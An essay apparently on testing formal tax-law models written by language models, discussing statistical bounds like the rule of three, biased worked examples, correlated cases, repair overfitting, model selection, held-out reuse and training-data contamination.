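A change in the law can make a correct model wrong even if the code stays the same. The three-line rule for state and local taxes contains the figures for 2025. In 2026 the basic limit rises to $40,400, so the old code gives too small a deduction to people who paid more than $40,000 and earned less than $500,000. The Congressional Research Service explains that under current law the limit rises by 1% a year until 2029 and returns to $10,000 in 2030. From then on, the old code would give too large a deduction to everyone who paid more than $10,000 and earned less than $600,000. That is a much larger group, but the code would still score perfectly on a test against the 2025 answer key.

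Changes in the law also change what people do. One of the two models that the Congressional Research Service compared assumes that people sell about 6% fewer assets when the tax rate on gains rises by 10%. The other assumes no response by default. If the first is closer to the truth, a tax increase changes the mix of tax returns as well as the correct answers.

A model's error rate can change even when the law and the code stay the same, because the population can shift. The model that leaves out the higher home-sale exemption for recently widowed people is wrong only when the gain exceeds $250,000. If house prices double and that limit doesn't change, the model will be wrong for many more widows and widowers.

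New features also expose software to new situations. If a tax program that once handled only wages starts to accept home sales, people who have sold homes will begin to use it. Strigini and Littlewood warn that a new feature can also change how often people use the old ones. They also note that people often use a new system in ways its designers didn't foresee. For some critical systems, they advise treating any modified program as new and estimating its profile again.

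They know of no definitive way to measure how accurate a profile is, even after the real one becomes known. They still advise collecting data from actual use and comparing it with the profile behind the tests, because a large difference is at least a warning. If only the frequencies have changed, the old passes still count, and the tester can put the new shares into Bishop and Povyakalo's formula without rerunning the tests. A kind of case that has become common but has few passes needs more tests.

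After a change in the law, the tester has to check the answer key first, and then whether any of the cases involve the change. A person who earns $60,000 and pays $8,000 in state and local taxes can deduct the full $8,000 in 2025, 2026 and 2030, so a model with an outdated limit on the deduction would still pass any number of cases like that.

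## Why worked examples are not a random sample

Testers seldom draw their cases at random from records. They mostly use worked cases that other people wrote or collected to explain a rule, to settle a dispute, or to check that software can send a file. Each purpose leads people to include some situations more often and leave out others.

### Examples in laws and regulations

US income tax regulations contain many short examples. Lawyers in the Office of Associate Chief Counsel draft these regulations (IRS, *Chief Counsel Regulation Handbook*), drawing partly on public comments and questions from taxpayers and tax practitioners (IRS, *Substantive Development of a Regulation Project*). People tend to ask about rules that confuse them. Under the US government's plain-language guidance (*Use examples*), the more complex a concept is, the more writers should consider an example. These questions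 and this guidance probably concentrate examples on difficult provisions. Returns for single people with one job and no deductions are very common but don't need examples to explain them.

Worked examples usually describe simple situations. A drafter illustrating the home-sale exemption has no reason to mention that the seller also earns tips.

Some examples are also part of the law. Under section 15AD of the Australian Government's *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* (2024), an example in an Act is not exhaustive and may extend the provision it illustrates. US courts disagree about whether examples in regulations are an independent source of law. Morse and Osofsky (2018), in *Regulating by Example*, argue that by default they should count as much as the rest of the regulation. Collins (2023), in *Misled by Example*, disagrees and argues that courts should treat an example under Auer deference,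 the doctrine by which they accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation. Agencies can also settle the matter in advance, as the US Treasury did for its regulations on foreign purchases of real estate. Its *Rules of construction and interpretation* (2020) make the examples informational only, so they cannot alter the text.

Suppose an Australian provision allows a deduction for travel between two workplaces, and an example below it allows an on-call nurse to deduct the drive from home to the hospital. A home isn't ordinarily a workplace, so the builder of a formal model would have to add a line for on-call nurses. The model would pass the example because of that line, which might never apply to another case. The pass would be poor evidence that the model handles on-call plumbers correctly, since the deduction may or may not extend to them. Morse and Osofsky recommend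 interpreting examples by analogy, as courts do with earlier judgments, so a lawyer would have to decide whether the plumber is enough like the nurse.

### Official tests for tax software

According to the IRS, developers of US tax software test their products in the Assurance Testing System before each filing season and must complete the scenarios that apply to them. The IRS list for tax year 2025 includes at least nine scenarios for individuals, numbered 1 to 8 and 12. Scenario 6 uses a form mainly for self-employed people in US territories such as Puerto Rico. Scenario 7 is a request for more time to file, and scenario 12 is a nonresident's return. The other six use the main tax form.

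Two of the nine scenarios cover nonresidents and people in the territories, who make up a far smaller share of real filers. Testing each type of form makes sense if the aim is to check that the IRS can receive it. The stated purposes of the 2014 edition of the IRS's *Test Package for Electronic Filers of Individual Income Tax Return* are to make sure that filers understand the mechanics of electronic filing and that transmitters can retrieve the agency's responses. Even if the nine scenarios had been a random sample of returns, nine passes would only bring the 95% upper bound on the error rate down to 28%.

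Timing also limits what the scenarios can cover. The IRS posted several of them in mid-September 2025 and opened testing on 14 October, before the tax year was over. The 2014 edition says that its writers worked from draft forms and that late legislation might affect the scenarios. A provision that Congress has just changed is a likely place for a new fault, and scenarios written early may not cover the change.

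### Benchmark cases

Analysts at Column Tax, where Bock and colleagues work, wrote the 51 TaxCalcBench returns by hand with invented data. Each test has a descriptive name, such as "hoh-multiple-w2-box12-codes" for a head of household with several wage statements that carry special codes. An analyst who wants to test a feature writes a return that has it, even if few taxpayers do. The company's engine also verified the returns, so the set is unlikely to include situations the engine couldn't handle.

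The returns are all federal and fairly simple. They cover wages, self-employment, capital gains, interest and dividends, and credits for children, child care and low-paid workers. Bock and colleagues list three filing statuses, which are single, married filing jointly and head of household. They don't mention married people who file separately, or the special status for some recently widowed people. One of Han and colleagues' reference programs got the status for widowed people wrong.

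Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) were more systematic in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. Their dataset, SARA, uses edited extracts from nine sections of the US tax code. For each subsection, they wrote one case where it applies and one where it doesn't, making 276 cases with yes-or-no answers. Another 100 cases require calculating the tax someone owes, usually by applying several sections together.

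The pairs give every subsection equal weight, so a rule about farm workers' unemployment tax counts as much as one that affects nearly every household. The rule being tested applies in half the cases, although many tax rules apply to only a small share of people. Suppose a rule applies to 1% of taxpayers. A model that omits it will fail the positive case, even though its error rate is only 1%. A model that wrongly applies the rule to 5% of everyone else has an error rate of about 5%, but a single negative case drawn at random would reveal the error only one time in 20.

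Negative cases, in which the rule does not apply, are rarely random. The writer usually starts from a situation where the rule applies and changes one fact, which tests one condition. For the higher home-sale limit for widowed people, the writer might pair a widow who sells one year after the death and gets the higher limit with one who sells three years after and does not. A model would pass both cases even if it never checked whether the couple would have qualified just before the death.

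### Disputes that reach a court

Court judgments also describe facts and give an answer, and they concern real people. But most tax returns never lead to a dispute, and most disputes settle before judgment. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explain which disputes reach judgment.

In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. Going to trial costs more than settling, so the two sides settle unless the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant. If the plaintiff's estimate is P, the defendant's estimate of the plaintiff's chance is D, and the judgment would be worth J, they go to trial when

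(P − D) × J > the two sides' trial costs − their settlement costs.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and each side would pay $15,000 for a trial or $5,000 for a settlement. They go to trial only if the plaintiff puts her chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does. If her car was stopped at a red light when the defendant hit it, both may put her chance at 95%, and they settle. If each driver claims to have had the green light, she may put it at 70% and he at 40%, and they go to court.

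Estimates this far apart are most likely when the facts are close to the line between winning and losing, where a small misjudgment changes the predicted result. Priest and Klein conclude that trials consist mostly of close cases. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the remaining trials lie closer to the line, and plaintiffs win about half of them, whatever share of all disputes they would have won. The one-half result requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. A tax authority that cares about precedent may have more to lose than the taxpayer, and it will then tend to settle the cases it expects to lose and win more than half of those it takes to trial.

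The later evidence supports selection better than it supports the 50% figure. Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared types of federal civil case and found that trial rates and plaintiff win rates varied together as a selection model predicts. Eisenberg (1990), in *Testing the Selection Effect*, also used federal cases and rejected 50% as a general description of the plaintiff win rate at trial.

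Shavell (1996) raises a more basic objection in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, which is that if one side knows facts the other doesn't, the parties may fail to settle a case that would look one-sided to anyone with all the facts. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that selection is usually only partial, so win rates at trial still carry information about the law and the underlying disputes. A tester can therefore expect close cases to be overrepresented among judgments, but can't assume that every judged case was close.

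A case that was close for the court may not be difficult for a formal model. Courts often decide a question that the model takes as an input, such as whether a horse farm is a business or a hobby. Once the judge has answered it, the tax follows by arithmetic that neither side disputed. A model could pass a hundred such cases by repeating the same easy calculation.

### Engineering benchmarks

Engineers have a similar problem with their standard test cases. Developers of fluid-flow software often test it on a square box of fluid whose lid slides sideways at a constant speed. *High-Re Solutions for Incompressible Flow Using the Navier-Stokes Equations and a Multigrid Method* (Ghia, Ghia and Shin, 1982) contains detailed solutions that developers still check their results against. This test is popular because the shape is simple and the fluid forms clear vortices.

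The published solutions for the box cover Reynolds numbers from 100 to 10,000. The Reynolds number measures the effect of a fluid's momentum relative to that of its viscosity, and around an airliner's wing at cruising speed it is in the tens of millions. The flow in the box is also two-dimensional with constant density, while the flow around the wing is three-dimensional and largely turbulent, and the air's density changes enough to matter. A program could match every published value for the box and still be badly wrong about the wing, because the test doesn't use its methods for turbulence and changing density.

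*Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2004) distinguishes the conditions in which experiments have checked a model from those in which engineers will use it. The two ranges may overlap completely, partly or not at all. Engineers can measure much of the gap between the two in speeds, temperatures or Reynolds numbers, and physical theory gives them some idea of what changes across it. Someone testing a tax model has no comparable scale for how much a widowed waiter's tax case differs from a single nurse's.

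### Combinations of rules

Worked cases from any source tend to cover too few combinations of provisions. Twenty provisions can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If a tester writes one case for each provision and involves no other provision in it, the 20 cases cover every provision but none of the pairs.

Some faults appear only when two rules apply to the same case. A home seller's taxable profit counts as income, and income above $500,000 reduces the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes. A model that calculates this limit from wages alone will be right in any example about a home sale without the deduction, or about a high earner without a home sale. But it will be wrong for a single person with wages of $450,000, a $400,000 profit on a home and $45,000 in state and local taxes. The exemption covers $250,000 of the profit, so total income is $600,000 and the 2025 deduction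 is $10,000, not the $40,000 the model allows.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined fault reports for several kinds of software, including the software in recalled medical devices, and counted how many conditions had to combine to trigger each failure. For example, a failure that occurs whenever the pressure is low needs one condition, while a failure that occurs only when the pressure is low and the volume is high needs two.

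| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cases that vary one condition at a time could have reliably triggered only 29% of the browser's failures, but two thirds of those in the medical devices. No failure in the table needed more than six conditions, which is encouraging for testers who choose combinations deliberately. But the records include only failures that somebody noticed and explained, so they probably understate the share that need a rare combination. The percentages also may not carry over to tax law, where one provision often refers to several others.

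A whole tax return tests more combinations of provisions than a case about one provision. If six provisions affect the result, the return covers 15 pairs. But the next return may cover mostly the same pairs, because many returns combine wages with children and the standard deduction. Han and colleagues' coverage figures don't show how many combinations their 51 returns tested, since cases can take every branch of a program without ever taking two particular branches together.

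### Thresholds and round numbers

People who write examples prefer amounts that make the arithmetic easy. A round number would hide the rounding fault in GPT-6's code for the tips deduction. An income of $160,000 is exactly $10,000 above the $150,000 threshold, so rounding up and rounding down both reduce the deduction by $1,000, and an unmarried waiter with $5,000 in tips gets the correct $4,000. Only one in 1,000 whole-dollar incomes is a multiple of $1,000, so almost any real case with tips and an income a little above the threshold would reveal the fault.

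Round incomes can also be more common than a tester expects, because people adjust their incomes to tax thresholds. Economists call a threshold a kink if the tax on each additional dollar changes there but the total tax doesn't jump. They call it a notch if the total tax jumps, so someone who earns slightly more can end up with less.

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for bunching, or unusual concentrations of people, at the kinks in the US income tax. He found clear bunching at the first kink of the earned income tax credit, where the credit reaches its maximum, but only among the self-employed, who have more control over the income they report. He also found bunching at the income where people start to owe tax, but none at the other kinks. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied Pakistan,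 where crossing a threshold raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Many taxpayers reported incomes just below these thresholds, and fewer than expected reported incomes just above them. Still, most people in the range where earning less would have left them better off stayed there.

For a formal model, a notch is more dangerous than a kink. Programmers often write "less than" where the law has "at most". This makes no difference at a kink, because both formulas give the same tax at the threshold, but at a notch it gives the wrong tax to everyone exactly on the threshold. Suppose the tax jumps for anyone with an income above 300,000 rupees. If incomes are spread evenly over every whole rupee up to a million, the mistake affects one person in a million. If instead 1% of taxpayers report exactly 300,000 to avoid the jump, the error rate is about 1%, or 10,000 times as high.

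A random sample of real returns would include the right proportion of taxpayers whose incomes bunch near the threshold between the two tax rates. A set of invented cases would not, unless the writer knew about bunching and imitated it. Cases with incomes of 250,000 and 350,000, for example, would test both rates but miss the fault.

### Missing and ambiguous facts

Examples usually supply all the facts the rule requires. The plain-language guidance reprints one from the Environmental Protection Agency's regulations on ozone. An area complies if the expected number of days above the limit averages at most one a year. In the example, a monitoring station has a valid reading for every day of the past three years, so the calculation is a simple average.

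Monitors sometimes break down, so the regulation has a formula that raises the count in proportion to the days without data, excluding days when officials may assume that ozone was low. Suppose a station records ozone on 300 of the 365 days each year and finds one day a year above the limit. If officials can make no assumption about the other 65 days, the estimate is 1 + (1/300) × 65, or about 1.2 days a year, and the area doesn't comply. A program that ignored missing days would calculate one day a year, and the area would appear to comply. The program would still pass the published example, because the correction there is zero.

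Bock and colleagues likewise assume that someone has already collected every document and entered every figure correctly. This is reasonable for testing calculation alone, so 51 passes bound the errors of a model given correct facts, not the errors of a whole tax service, where a taxpayer may forget a form or misunderstand a question.

Other test sets have a convention for facts that a case leaves out. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), an audit of nine public benchmarks, explains that in the SARA material an exception counts as absent unless the case establishes it. This convention gives every case a definite answer, but in a benefits office a fact may be missing only because nobody asked about it.

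Sometimes the correct answer is conditional. One benchmark in the audit uses guidance on workplace grievances, under which a worker may be able to bring a relative to the meeting, depending on the employer's procedure. If the case doesn't describe the procedure, neither yes nor no is correct. A model that can only return yes or no will get every such case wrong in use, but a test set with only definite answers can't reveal these errors.

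Benchmarks can also lack facts by accident. Xiao and Cai found a case adapted from SARA for another benchmark, LegalBench, whose statute extract left out the tax rates needed to reach the answer. They also examined PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether a record of someone's actions broke a policy. In a test set of 11,545 records, 143 had the same input as another record with a different answer. Any program that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with the answer key on at least 61 of them. The inputs may have omitted details that distinguished these records, or some may have been labelled wrongly.

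No formal model can get a perfect score on a set of worked examples in which two cases have the same available facts but different correct answers. A set that allows a perfect score has no such conflicts, perhaps because its writers avoided or removed every situation that the available facts don't settle. These situations will still come up in use.

### When harder cases are enough

Chosen cases may still be harder than typical ones, because drafters illustrate complex provisions and courts hear many close disputes. A model that passes such cases might do even better on ordinary ones. Let c be the model's error rate on cases chosen in this way, and u its error rate in use. If c is at least as large as u, any upper bound on c is also an upper bound on u. Passing all of 51 independent draws from a pool of harder cases would then support 5.7% as a conservative upper bound on u.

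The cases also have to be harder for the model, not only for people. Bock and colleagues found some evidence that the two kinds of difficulty are linked. When language models calculated tax returns directly, they got some of the simplest ones right but reliably failed on parts of the law with complicated eligibility rules, such as the credits for children and low-paid workers.

The same models also failed at a simple clerical step. Taxpayers with taxable income below $100,000 must look up their tax in a table, which gives one amount for each $50 range of income. The models often applied the percentage rates instead. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789 where the table gives $2,792. Bock and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their strict and lenient scores, some 15 to 20% of returns, to this mistake. A formal model can contain equally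 simple mistakes, such as the missing colon that kept Claude Opus 5.5's Virginia code from finding any dates of birth.

The argument works best when a hard case uses all the steps of an ordinary one and adds more. A complicated return usually ends with the same tax table as a simple one, so passing it is also evidence that the table is right. But an exception often replaces the ordinary rule. Suppose a programmer types the basic home-sale limit as $205,000 instead of $250,000 but gets the widowed person's $500,000 limit right. Most people would find a recently widowed seller with a profit of $480,000 a difficult case, but the model would pass it without using the wrong figure. It would still give the wrong answer for every other single seller who qualifies for the full exemption and makes more than $205,000.

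Builders can get evidence about which cases are harder by running early drafts of the model on both the chosen cases and a random sample with known answers. If the drafts fail the chosen cases more often, the argument becomes more plausible for the finished model. The argument could still be wrong, because the builders will have fixed the faults that the chosen cases exposed, and the remaining faults may mostly affect ordinary cases.

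## Related cases, repaired models and reused tests

The rule of three can give too low a bound even when every case comes from the right population, because it also assumes that the cases are independent and that nobody has adjusted the model to them. People often write worked cases in groups of related cases, which makes them dependent, and builders adjust the model whenever they use a failed case to correct it.

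### Families of similar cases

Once a writer has worked out one situation in full, they can easily produce more cases by changing a detail. Suppose a set of 60 cases consists of 12 basic situations, such as a home sale after a divorce, with five versions of each. A model that encodes the divorce rule correctly will probably pass all five versions of that sale, and one that doesn't will probably fail most of them, so the fifth pass adds much less evidence than the first.

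The five cases are dependent because they were all taken from one drawn situation. A fault that affects many cases doesn't make them dependent by itself. GPT-5.5's faulty refund line spoiled every return with a refund, but if someone had drawn the returns separately and at random, each would have had the same chance of failing, whatever happened to the others.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), which describes a test of cultural values in language models, gives the formula, due to Kish:

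design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the average number of cases in a group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent cases that would provide as much evidence. For 60 cases in 12 groups of five:

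| Correlation within a group | Design effect | Cases they count for | 95% upper bound after 60 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 22.1% |

These bounds are approximate, except in the top and bottom rows. The design effect describes how much an average varies, but the bound depends on the probability of no failures, which the correlation alone doesn't determine. Suppose each group has a 50% chance that its five cases all share one result and a 50% chance that they are independent. The correlation is then 0.5, but the exact bound is 8.5%. The highest bound that a correlation of 0.5 allows is 14.3%, so the approximation is close to the most cautious value.

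Builders can't estimate the correlation from a perfect score, because there are no failures to compare. They could estimate it from the failures of early drafts. Otherwise they can count each group as one case, which is always safe if the groups are independent. For the 60 cases, that means using the bottom row.

Tests of language models often include several questions about the same passage of text. For such groups, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a group as a single observation if its results are perfectly correlated. Clustering doesn't help when every case passes, because the standard error is zero either way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against using standard confidence intervals for small sets of grouped questions.

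Related cases can also provide more evidence than independent ones. For each tax rule, Holzenberger and colleagues paired a case where the rule applies with one where it doesn't. A model that always applies the rule must fail one case in each pair, but it could pass two random cases if the rule applied in both.

### Small doubts about independence

Testers may be fairly sure, but not certain, that their cases are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out how much a small doubt about independence matters. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which takes a few stated prior beliefs and finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

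In their model of testing, x is the failure rate and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. The probability of n passes is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ) × x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the probability of n passes is 1 − x however large n is.

Salako and Zhao found that as passes accumulate, confidence that the failure rate is below a target first rises and then falls towards zero. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the target is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and an assessor starts with these beliefs:

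- a 75% chance that the system fails once in 100,000 demands and the tests are independent
- a 0.35% chance that it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 and the tests are perfectly correlated
- otherwise, that it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 and the tests are independent.

The assessor's confidence that the system meets the target rises from 75% to 88% after 10,000 passes and 98.7% after 100,000, then falls to about 1% after a million. Even the good system would have only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million independent tests, while perfectly correlated tests would produce a million passes almost every time. Correlation between the tests, which the assessor initially thought unlikely, is now the best explanation for the passes.

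A small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the bound. In Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the 99% upper bound after 100,000 passes is 0.000047 if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

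Confidence falls to zero only if the assessor rules out the possibility that the software has no faults. Otherwise, the absence of faults could explain a long run of passes, as could positive correlation, and confidence levels off. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 5% probability of positive correlation, it approaches 93%. Someone might reasonably believe that a leap-year function has no faults, but that is much harder to believe of a 10,000-line tax program.

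A few failures can also help, because tests that include both passes and failures can't be perfectly correlated, but the assessor then needs many more passes to reach the same confidence. If there are no failures, more passes of the same kind won't show whether the system is good or the tests are all too easy. Salako and Zhao advise looking for other evidence to rule out explanations other than a good system.

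### Models repaired until they pass

The rule of three doesn't apply when builders keep correcting a model until it passes every case, because a perfect score is then certain. In the extreme case, a program could pass by storing the answers to those cases.

More often, a repair works for the failed case and some similar cases. Suppose the rule that caps the deduction for state and local taxes lacks its $10,000 floor, and the repair set includes someone with an income of $700,000 who paid $45,000 in these taxes and should get a $10,000 deduction. A language model might set the cap at $10,000 for incomes above $650,000. The case now passes, but someone with an income of $620,000 still gets a cap of $4,000 instead of $10,000.

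The Law&Order prompt discourages such repairs by telling the language model to follow the form instructions, not to use the expected outputs, and to prefer simple arithmetic to hard-coded examples. This probably improves the repairs, but the repair loop still runs until every cell matches, so a perfect score on the repair set is no evidence of a low error rate.

A held-out set avoids the problem because builders cannot have fitted the model to cases they didn't use to build it. The set stops being held out once they use one of its failures to correct the model. According to Salako and Zhao, engineers who find a failure in a nuclear protection system take the system offline, fix it and resume testing with a new sequence of demands.

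Repairs can break what used to work too. GPT-6's 2024 program had a perfect score with direct translation but not after self-debugging. Han and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5's scores fluctuated a lot under self-debugging, on both the repair set and the held-out returns.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Software engineers have studied this problem for more than a decade in automated program repair, where a computer writes a patch meant to fix a fault in the code. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches from early repair systems. Some passed the tests but damaged the program's intended functions, and others did not produce the intended test results. The same year, Smith and colleagues repaired small programs using one set of tests and checked them with a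 second, independently written set. Better repair tests led to better results on the second set. Patches by novice programmers also overfitted, meaning they passed the repair tests without fixing the fault in general.

Long and Rinard looked at all the patches that two repair systems could have produced. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, so a system that accepted the first patch to pass was likely to accept a wrong one.

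Language models also overfit. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two language models wrote patches for 449 tasks and refined them using tests generated by another AI system. The researchers then ran withheld tests on the patches.

| Language model | Passed generated tests at first | Of these, failed withheld tests | Passed after refinement | Of these, failed withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
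| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Refinement gave each language model 22 more patches that passed the generated tests. Assuming it didn't change the patches that already passed, 27 of these 44 extra patches (61%) were wrong, compared with 27% of the patches that passed on the first attempt. Some of this difference must come from the tasks, since the ones that needed refinement were presumably harder. Still, passing after refinement was clearly weaker evidence that a patch was correct than passing on the first attempt. Both language models are now several generations old.

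Larger audits have used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. One audit, called PatchDiff, examined 877 patches from three AI systems, all of which had passed the benchmark's chosen tests. When its researchers ran all the tests the projects' developers had written, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They also found 260 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. A difference isn't always a mistake. Of 77 such patches they inspected by hand, 22 were wrong, four were correct and 51 were unclear.

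Another audit, SWE-ABS, added stronger tests, and 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed before now failed. Some of the failed patches may be valid, because the new tests drew on the developers' fixes and could reject a different but acceptable solution. The researchers had already changed or removed such tests for 53 of the 500 problems.

Each of these percentages is the share of patches with at least one wrong or suspicious behaviour. They aren't error rates in the sense used for a formal model, because a wrong patch may still work for nearly every user.

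AI systems now often write the tests as well as the patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks such tests against 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, the best main setup wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix for 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled incorrect one for only 9% of tasks.

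### Choosing the best of several models

Builders can spoil a held-out set without repairing anything, by trying several finished models on it and keeping the one that does best. If they test enough bad models, one will eventually pass by luck.

Suppose k models take the same n random cases. A model with an error rate above p passes them all with probability less than (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). The probability that at least one such model passes is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most k × e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives a bound that holds for whichever model the builders choose, provided that it passed every case:

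k × e^(−pn) = 0.05
p = ln(k/0.05) / n

With k = 1 this is the rule of three. The models don't have to be independent of one another. For 51 cases the bound grows as follows:

| Models tried | 95% upper bound after 51 passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 9 | 10.2% |
| 20 | 11.7% |
| 1,000 | 19.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues tested nine programs, generated with three language models and three methods, on the 2024 returns, and two had perfect scores. The right figure is 10.2% for anyone who picks one of these two because of its score, and 5.9% for someone who had decided on GPT-6 with Law&Order before seeing any results. The count has to include the programs that failed, because the builders would have been just as willing to choose one of those if it had passed.

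The bound rises slowly with k, so it is practical to generate many programs and choose among them. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to propose k programs based on training examples, then uses held-out cases to choose between them. The language model can be unreliable as long as it produces at least one good program in k attempts.

*Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) makes a similar argument about a longer search. The bound depends on how many finished programs are tested on the held-out cases, not on the programs' length or the number of drafts the search went through. If the same cases had also guided the search, the bound would have to cover every program the search could have produced.

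That number is enormous. There are up to 2^b programs that are b bits long, so for a program fitted freely to the cases, 2^b takes the place of k:

p = (b × ln 2 + ln 20) / n

With 51 cases, the bound reaches 100% when b is about 69 bits, which is fewer than nine characters of ordinary text. If each of the 10,000 lines of the tax program contained only ten bits of information, a bound below 100% would require about 69,000 cases, and a bound of 1% would require nearly seven million.

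Only the part of the program that depends on the cases has to count toward b. If a language model wrote the first draft without seeing them, b can be the length of the repairs alone. Even so, a single repaired line usually has more than nine characters. When the bound is 100%, the program may still be good, and most repairs by a competent programmer are probably sound, but the passes alone can't show this.

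### Using a held-out set more than once

When a model fails a held-out test, its builders will want to improve it and try again. How much less useful the held-out cases then become as a test depends on what the builders learn from each attempt.

Suppose the people repairing the model learn only whether it passed all 51 cases, and they stop at the first success or after 20 attempts. Every failure gives them the same information, so they could produce only 20 versions, and the bound on the error rate is 11.7%, as for 20 separate models. If they instead learn the number of correct answers each time, they can respond differently to 50 than to 12. Within four attempts, they could produce any of about 135,000 versions, and the bound is 29%. If they learn the numbers of the failed cases but not their contents, the bound is 75% by the second attempt.

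Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a general result of this kind in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If k bits are enough to describe everything the analyst has learned from the data so far, there are at most 2^k possibilities for what the analyst has learned, and the probability that the next conclusion is misleading can be up to 2^k times as high as with fresh data. This is the worst case, and an analyst who isn't trying to exploit the test will usually raise the probability much less.

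Their remedy is to release as little information as possible. An algorithm they call Thresholdout keeps the held-out set hidden and answers questions about, for example, a model's accuracy:

1. It calculates the accuracy on the training set, which the analyst can see, and on the held-out set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted.
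3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold also contains random noise, so the analyst can't work out the exact held-out figure by asking many slightly different questions. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few answers reveal overfitting.

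This is of little use for a set of 51 tax returns. Under the paper's formulas, answering 20 questions to within five percentage points requires more than 500,000 held-out cases, even if the budget allows for only one overfitted model. The formulas are conservative, so a smaller set might work in practice, but without a guarantee. With a small set, the tester can either limit each report to pass or fail and count the attempts, or get new cases.

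Han and colleagues write that they run the final program on the test set once, but they also plot its accuracy on the test set after each round of repair. This does no harm unless someone used those scores to choose a program or decide when to stop, in which case each round added another candidate to the selection.

### Cases in the training data

A language model may have been trained on the test cases before anyone asks it to write a formal model. Bock and colleagues published their returns in 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026. Han and colleagues had no control over OpenAI's training data.

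If the language model has memorized the correct tax rules, or a good open-source program that implements them, the formal model will be more accurate in use as well as on the tests. This is quite possible, because OpenTaxSolver's code is public. The score is misleading, however, if the language model has memorized the answers to the 51 returns. Stored answers would be visible in the formal model's code, which gives some protection. But the language model could also use memorized answers less visibly, for example to decide between two ways of rounding.

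Han and colleagues tested three language models on both the 2024 and 2025 returns. With direct translation, all three did better on the 2024 returns. Exposure to the 2024 material in training could explain the difference, but the 2025 forms also contain new rules that would make them harder.

Researchers working on coding benchmarks have the same difficulty. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which language models such as OpenAI's o3-mini could fix most of the problems in SWE-bench but did worse on problems from outside it. Some benchmarks now use only problems that appeared after a language model's training ended. Wu and colleagues point out that a lower score on newer problems doesn't prove that the old score came from memory, because the problems themselves are different. They also distinguish the leaking of problems into training data from overfitting,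 since a new problem can still have weak tests.

Answers can also leak through the task description. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports that when Aleithan and colleagues checked one coding agent's successful patches in 2024, 32.7% were for problems whose description or comments contained the solution. Another 31.1% had passed inadequate tests. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%.

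New test cases for a tax model are fairly easy to make. A tester can draw fresh records after the language model's training ends, change the amounts, and work out the answers from the law. Changing only the amounts in a published return is less effective, because the language model may have memorized which rules that return involves.

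## Passes that hide an error

A model can pass a case with a wrong answer if the answer key contains the same mistake or the comparison doesn't detect the difference. It can also reach the right answer by applying the wrong rules, and a test that checks only answers won't detect that error.

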